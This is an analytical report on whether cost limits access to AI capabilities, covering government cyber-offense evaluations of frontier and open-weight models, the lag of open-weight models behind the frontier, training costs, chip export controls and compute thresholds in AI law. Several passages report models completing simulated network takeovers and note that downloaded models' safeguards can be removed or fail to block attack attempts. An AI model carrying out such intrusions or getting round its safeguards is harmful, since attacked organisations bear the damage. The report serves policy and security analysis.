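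Even at this price, cost would have kept few attackers out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at the maximum length at about $85 with Opus 4.6. With the same mix of tokens, an attempt with Mythos Preview would cost about $425 and a success about $1,400 on average, which is probably less than a consultant would charge for 20 hours.

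Anthropic had to decide who could have access because price no longer limited it. It wrote that "the cost, effort, and level of expertise" needed to find and exploit flaws had dropped dramatically, and that such abilities would soon spread to others.

### How long the restriction lasted

OpenAI caught up within weeks. Its GPT-5.5, released that same April, also completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* cited GPT-5.5's result as a sign that Mythos Preview was less of an exception than Anthropic had suggested. However, GPT-5.5's customers did not get the full ability, because the versions on sale have safeguards meant to block attacks. AISI's tests measure what a model can do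 without those safeguards.

Open-weight models took longer, but their users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack once in ten attempts and that its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

| Model | Date | Who could use it | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attacks |
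|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | paying customers | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr. 2026 | selected organizations | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | anyone (open-weight) | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | anyone (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models | by July 2026 | varied | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models. In all 41 tasks, it failed to reach the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best models reached it in about 20. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the private evaluator Irregular,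 found that the model did much better than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing on the firm's harder set of tasks.

Moonshot announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the model still solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33% for Kimi K3. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so removing it reduced the improvement by only about a sixth.

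Most of the gain must have come from training that was not about hacking. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model starts from Kimi K3 and adds much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, including programming. Anthropic likewise attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If a model that learns to code well also learns to hack, a developer can't easily sell the coding ability without the hacking ability. Someone who downloads the model could also try to train it on any hacking material the developer left out.

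Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In December AISI reported that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on new tests, not with Mythos Preview on the old one, so the seven-month lag behind Mythos Preview is an inference that assumes the June model was at least as good as the April one.

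Anthropic's partners thus had about seven months in which no open-weight model could match what they were using. Anthropic loosened its own restriction on October 6, shortly before that period ended, by letting security professionals who pass a check use its most capable models with fewer blocks on security work.

### What an attacker still has to pay for

Open-weight models also lowered the price. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These are list prices, and a criminal who wanted to hide the traffic would have to run the model privately. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which rent for about $105 an hour in total at the $3 rate that Karpathy used. That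 is too expensive for a bored teenager, but a gang that demands $500,000 from each victim could easily afford it.

An attack requires more than a model. The attackers also have to choose victims who can pay, set up servers that the police can't easily trace, and collect the ransom without getting caught. These skills take time and money to acquire, and none of the benchmarks measures them. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, people still chose the targets.

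The benchmarks are also easier than real attacks. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts inside the network, no defender is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The newer simulations are only partial evidence on this question, because neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

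Cheap tools help defenders too, and a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had already fixed the OpenBSD and video flaws the model had found, along with several in Linux that together could have given an ordinary user complete control of a machine. In the 2025 contest, the AI systems fixed 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix, according to DARPA.

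A patch protects only the organizations that install it, and they have little time to do so. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. It predicted that defenders would divide into those who keep pace with AI and a large group who do not. The networks that current models can already attack in tests are weakly defended, so the second group has the most to lose from lower prices.

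### How the 2024 forecast did

| Prediction of January 2024 | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced uses before 2025 | 65–75% | held, as far as is publicly known |
| Sophisticated uses only by well-resourced groups | 80–90% | held through 2024, doubtful by August 2025 |
| Help with malware only for capable attackers | 80–90% | failed by August 2025 |
| Barriers matter less as better models spread | 40–50% | happened |
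| Capable groups sell AI tools to anyone who pays | 95% or more | the documented seller had little skill |

The prediction in the second row was correct if "to 2025" meant the end of 2024. If it covered the full two years, the prediction failed with about five months to go, assuming a lone criminal's extortion of 17 organizations counts as sophisticated. The verdict on the first row is also less certain than it looks, because a state that used AI for an advanced attack in 2024 would have kept quiet about it.

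The NCSC was mostly right about the timing but wrong about what an attacker would need. It estimated the cost of building a hacking model from a private collection of malware, and building one may well have been beyond any criminal. Companies then spent far more on general models that could program, and attackers used those for the price of a subscription. Expertise has remained a barrier for longer than data or money. People still made the important decisions in the state-backed campaign, though the ransomware seller's case shows that simpler crimes no longer required expertise.

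The agency's 2025 prediction that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 has held so far. Models have completed such attacks only in simulations where they started inside the network. The prediction would fail if somebody documented an attack on a well-defended organization in which a model did everything from the break-in to the theft without a skilled person's help.

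## Where cost has kept most developers out

Most of the cost-based arguments that failed were about reaching a fixed level of capability. Arguments about the frontier have been more accurate, because the cost of training the best model of the day has risen faster than most developers' budgets.

### The price of the best model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 41 models, each of which was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released. They calculated how much value the hardware lost during the final training run and added the price of electricity. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The most expensive model was GPT-4, at $40 million.

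Altman's figure of more than $100 million probably covers more than the final training run. Including experiments and failed runs, the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Salaries were an additional cost. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 284 contributors, up from 25 for GPT-3.

A newcomer needs far more than $40 million. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. An established company can reuse the chips to train its next model or serve customers. A start-up has to raise the whole sum or find someone who will rent it thousands of chips at once.

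Cottier and colleagues extrapolated the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4³·⁸ ≈ $1.1 billion.

They expected only a handful of large companies and government institutions to be able to compete at that price. The forecast seems roughly on course. The trend implies a cost of about $220 million for February 2025, or about $480 million at cloud rental prices. Epoch AI's $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 lies between the two.

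A later model, Grok 4, may have cost close to $1 billion to train. Epoch AI estimates that the model, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 cost about $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at that price Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million. The richest developers can now afford a billion-dollar run without strain. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 billion on compute about every nine days.

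### What smaller budgets buy

The same DeepSeek price gives a rough idea of what other groups can afford. The figures below cover one successful training run and exclude the costs of research, staff and failed runs.

| Budget | Training compute | Model with roughly this much compute |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | GPT-2 (2019) |
| $500,000 | 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| $10 million | 6 × 10²⁴ | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
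| $100 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| $800 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (July 2025) |

A university laboratory with half a million dollars can now pay for as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and today's algorithms would give it a better model. But Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Academics can do more with government hardware. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

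Most developers no longer disclose their training compute, so it is hard to count how many have reached each level. Epoch AI's estimates put at least four above 10²⁵ FLOP: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. Grok 4 is the only model with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. The true counts must be higher, since Epoch AI has no estimates for most recent closed models, including Google's. The usual rule for estimating training compute puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below 10²⁵.

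At DeepSeek's price, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million, which many start-ups can raise. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, and few start-ups can raise that much for a single run that might fail.

### How far behind the others are

The usual measure of a developer's lag is the time since the frontier reached the level of its best model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best proprietary model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

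Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, tends to find longer lags. Its method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. In the spring of 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 did better, matching Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

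| Model or group | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Dec. 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Amazon Ergo, Dec. 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr. 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |

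An eight-month lag means a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro, but on CAISI's scale its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

### Why the estimates differ

How far behind V4 Pro appears depends mostly on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some are private, so developers can't train on the questions. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA Diamond exam, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs into other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the private ones. The private results are probably closer to what users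 experience with unfamiliar work.

The lag also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and eight months behind GPT-5. Raschka measures from a higher-scoring model, which gives the shorter lag.

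Older models show how much the choice of comparison can matter. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from the early years of chatbots and found that open-weight models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind, which matches the time since GPT-4o's release.

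Estimates also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Figures from release days therefore make open-weight models look closer than they are on average. All of these comparisons also count from the date a model is announced or goes on sale. Raschka points out that a developer may have had the model for months by then, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

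Forecasts for China vary just as much. In July 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. Raschka later put that model 95 days behind. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

### Chip export controls

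The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions are an attempt to create a cost barrier. Chinese developers have to use slower chips, rent computers abroad or pay smugglers, all of which make training more expensive for them than for their American rivals. Shortly before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. No outcome could show that the policy missed that goal, so its success is hard to judge.

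Some developers say chip export controls have hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with a chip shortage. The leading Chinese open-weight models released between mid-2025 and January 2026 mostly took 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

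But a lack of money could produce the same pattern. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so it could hardly have paid for a frontier training run even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took about as much compute to train as the Chinese ones, though no export rule applied to OpenAI. Alibaba is a better test because it is rich. Its Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-5's total, which suggests that chips were scarce or that Alibaba chose to spend its money elsewhere.

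The second explanation is also plausible. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who see two strategies, with American developers using plentiful chips to maximize performance and Chinese developers trading some performance for efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to both industry constraints and government priorities.

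Better algorithms make the effect of the controls even harder to see. At the growth rates in the section on forecasts, effective compute at the frontier increases about 10.7-fold a year. A developer with k times less of it should therefore trail by

ln(k) / ln(10.7) years.

A tenfold gap in training compute would mean a lag of about a year. The actual gap seems to be larger than that, but the measured lags are only four to eight months, which correspond to a two- to fivefold gap. Unless the benchmarks overstate what their models can do, Chinese developers must have made up the difference, perhaps through more efficient methods or distillation. That difference is a factor of about two to five, close to the "several-fold" gap that Epoch AI thinks distillation can offset.

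A short lag does not show that the controls failed, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. By the same formula, Chinese developers would have gained five to six months if they could have trained with three times as much compute. That is a rough upper limit on the delay a threefold shortage of chips can cause while everything else stays the same. A delay of that length could explain most of the present lag, but it is far from enough to keep a capability out of China permanently.

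### A model too expensive to keep on sale

The price of using frontier models, as well as the cost of training them, keeps developers out. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8 and did as well or better on many tasks. In July, it stopped offering GPT-4.5 through its API.

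An answer of 1,000 tokens from GPT-4.5 cost about 15 cents, so developers could still use it, but it was too expensive for products that need millions of answers. OpenAI evidently preferred to use its chips for something else. Anyone who predicted that GPT-4.5 would be too expensive for wide use would have been right for as long as developers could buy it, but a prediction that its abilities would stay too expensive would have been wrong in less than two months.

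### Whether a lead keeps its value

Under the performance effect, every group gets more for the same money as costs fall, so the developers that spend the most should stay ahead. In the published version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues add that these developers should therefore test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT accept that the largest spenders stay ahead but argue that the lead will be worth less and less. Their working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (summarized in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026), starts from the same observation as Thompson's 2021 warning, that each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement than the one before. In 2021 this seemed to be a reason to expect progress to stop, but in the newer paper it is a reason to expect small budgets to catch up.

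The paper compares a frontier developer, whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget, train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. Performance is measured by the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the correct answer. In simplified form,

loss = E + k / C^γ,

where C is effective compute, E is a minimum that no amount of compute can reduce, and k and γ are constants. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of a each year, the difference between the two developers after t years is proportional to

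a^(−γt) − (3.6a)^(−γt).

The difference is zero at the start, rises, and then falls back toward zero. If hardware doubles every two years, algorithms double every eight months (so a ≈ 4), and γ ≈ 0.15, a typical value for language models, the difference peaks after a little over three years and takes about six more to halve. Even under these assumptions, a large spender keeps a noticeable lead for a long time.

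The assumptions also favor the small developer. Leading companies keep some of their algorithms secret, and if AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, its competitors don't share that benefit. Developers' data also differ. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies when developers train on synthetic data, which now make up much of the later stages of training. They also make an exception for contests such as games, where a small difference in ability can decide who wins. Cyberattacks may well be such contests.

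A small difference in loss may also make a substantial difference in usefulness. The model doesn't show whether it does, because it predicts how well systems guess the next word, while customers care about whether a program runs.

Current evidence supports parts of both views. Nobody has come near the frontier with $1,000, so the paper's "meek" developer is still far behind. Vergnes's $998 model beats GPT-2 but is much weaker than DeepSeek's models. The developers that do stay close to the frontier spend millions of dollars per training run. Among them, however, spending has not predicted rank well. Grok 4 took an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower on Epoch AI's index, 147.4 to 150.0. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. The three models' confidence intervals overlap, so they may be equally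 good. Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Percentages like these tend to shrink anyway as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI's second estimate of the lag in months was slightly longer than its first, and the LessWrong post found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025. By Raschka's measure, however, the gap was wider then, at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, than for either of Moonshot's latest models.

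The MIT argument is more accurate about what customers want. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because of their low cost, customizability and near-frontier performance. Mozilla found an open-weight model two index points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price, and concluded that open-weight and closed models are both good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Many buyers evidently don't need the best model, so a lead of a few months is worth little to them. It is worth much more to someone with a task that only the best model can do, or to a defender who has to find a flaw before an attacker does.

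### How much time a lead buys

In general abilities, the leading companies' models are about three to eight months ahead of those anyone can download. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison. Anthropic's estimate is shorter. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. This suggests that Anthropic's partners had less lead time than the seven months inferred earlier from Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least for turning flaws into working attacks. They used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

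These leads are short because a few companies that can afford large training runs release their models for free. Without those models, cost would keep most groups out for much longer. GPT-5's training compute would cost about $106 million at DeepSeek's price, which is 212 times the budget of a laboratory with $500,000. If the cost of training to a fixed standard falls 3- to 4-fold a year, the laboratory would have to wait four to five years to train a model as good as GPT-5. But eight months after GPT-5's release, it could download Kimi K2.6, which scored higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

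## Rules that draw the line at training cost or compute

Since 2023, most laws on advanced AI have used training compute, sometimes together with training cost, to decide which models need oversight. This spares small developers, who can't afford to train a model above the threshold. It protects the public only if those developers can't afford a dangerous model either, so the argument for these laws depends on cost. The laws also don't apply to a laboratory that downloads a finished model, because it hasn't trained anything.

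### What crossing the line triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold based on training compute in October 2023. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, along with the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. No known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP at the time. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

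The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the threshold had not changed by July 2026. Developers in this class have to evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

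In Europe, training compute above the line only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

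In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that set thresholds for both compute and cost. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train, at the average market price of cloud compute, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created another covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, warning in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Exactly one year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which sets the same compute threshold but imposes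 lighter duties.

Under SB 53, everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the requirement for annual outside audits and the ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also copied most of California's definitions.

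| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological models | reports to the government | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | in force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | safeguards against catastrophic harm | vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | model and incident reports; risk plan for large developers | in force since January 2026 |
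| New York RAISE Act, original | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or distillation for over $5 million | safety plan, audits, limits on deployment | replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | much as in California, plus registration | takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | reports; plans and audits for larger developers | introduced July 2026 |

Illinois adopted its own law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first to require annual outside audits, a requirement New York had just dropped. The federal FRONTIER Act would override the central parts of all three state laws. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

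None of these rules bans training or selling a model simply because it has crossed the line. The closest thing to a ban is an emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers above the line. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model for up to 90 days after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order only with a new finding.

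### New York's distillation clause

The original RAISE Act was the only one of these laws with a separate rule for copies. It covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

The amendment that deleted the clause removed little protection. Fine-tuning s1 on a Gemini model's answers had cost about $21, and DeepSeek's extra training for R1 had cost $294,000. Copies this cheap would have remained exempt even if the strong model had been a frontier model under the law. The clause would mainly have affected a large company that spent heavily on distillation, and such a company might well have eventually passed the compute line anyway.

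Under the amended law, a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York count the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but neither state's law mentions the compute that went into a teacher model. Both define a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model therefore seems to be exempt, though Cooley advises such companies to check.

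### How quickly a line goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, after t years it takes only

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP.

At a threefold rate per year, this reaches 10²⁵ operations after ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years. It takes 5.7 years at the slowest rate Tadepalli pooled (1.5-fold a year) and just over one year at the fastest (7.5-fold). Cheaper chips do not affect this calculation, because the law's threshold is a number of operations, regardless of their cost.

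A threshold in dollars becomes outdated faster than one in compute because chips also get cheaper. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold in 1.6 years. SB 1047 had a further problem because it would have covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost. At DeepSeek's price of late 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $160 million. At the same rate of hardware improvement, that would have fallen below $100 million by about the spring of 2026, and after that a model could have passed the compute threshold without costing enough for the bill to apply.

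The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP dates from October 2023. By the time New York's law takes effect in January 2027, developers should need only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as 10²⁶ FLOP would have produced in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly that much compute for training, at a cost of about $5 million.

Meanwhile, more developers can afford to cross any fixed line. Spending on the largest training runs has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of compute per dollar about 1.4-fold, so a line meant to single out the leading developers would have to rise about 3.5-fold annually. For the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, on which negotiators agreed in December 2023, three years make an enormous difference:

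| Purpose of the line | Annual change needed | Where it should be in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every model with a given capability | divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Cover only developers at the frontier | multiply by 3.5 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand. At DeepSeek's price, a training run at the lower one costs about $600,000, so the law would cover university laboratories, while a run at the higher one costs nearly $700 million, so the law would cover almost no one.

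Lawmakers have mostly chosen to update their rules as the frontier moves. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". SB 53 requires annual recommendations, starting in January 2027, on how to keep its definition aimed at frontier models. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need more legislation. By the calculation above, that could happen within a few years.

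### Models on the wrong side

Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored almost equally on Epoch AI's index, but their training compute differed widely. Epoch AI estimates that training them took about 6 × 10²⁴, 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively. Kimi K2.5 is therefore below both the European and American lines, GPT-5 is above only the European one, and Grok 4, which scored lowest of the three, is above both. The estimates are rough, and Grok 4's is speculative, but Grok 4 would fall below the American line only if its estimate were five times too high.

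OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Kimi K2.5's similar general ability may justify the same precaution, but a general score is only weak evidence of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

Compute thresholds are even more likely to miss specialized models. A model trained on viral proteins might be dangerous even if its training used a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP, which supports Newsom's objection. Biden's order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. SB 53, which Newsom signed, has no such threshold and applies only to general-purpose models trained on broad data, so it does not cover the specialized models he warned about.

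Many models above the European compute threshold no longer stand out. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone has been able to download it since July 2024, and Kimi K2.5 is far more capable with about a sixth of the compute. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies made such models. At DeepSeek's price, reaching it costs about $16 million. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

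France and Germany had already asked for a higher threshold to relieve local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also favored revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a revision.

Raising the compute threshold would make sense if experience had shown that models at the current threshold are safe. The growing number of developers above it is a poor reason to raise it, because a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 can do much more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. The 2026 model may be unremarkable next to its rivals and still have the capabilities that worried the negotiators.

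### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody has been good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which no deployed model had then crossed, directed attention to hypothetical models and away from the harm existing ones were doing.

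One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but the gap in training compute, the measure these laws use, is smaller because Meta trained Llama on far more text. By the usual rule, Llama 3 8B took 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model needed about a fifth of the compute. That still supports Hooker's point, and a fivefold saving in a year exceeds the threefold rate used above.

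Two months before Hooker's essay, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but argued that regulators can measure it cheaply, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until a model exists, and by then somebody could already have stolen or misused it. They therefore proposed using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, which would then determine what the developer has to do.

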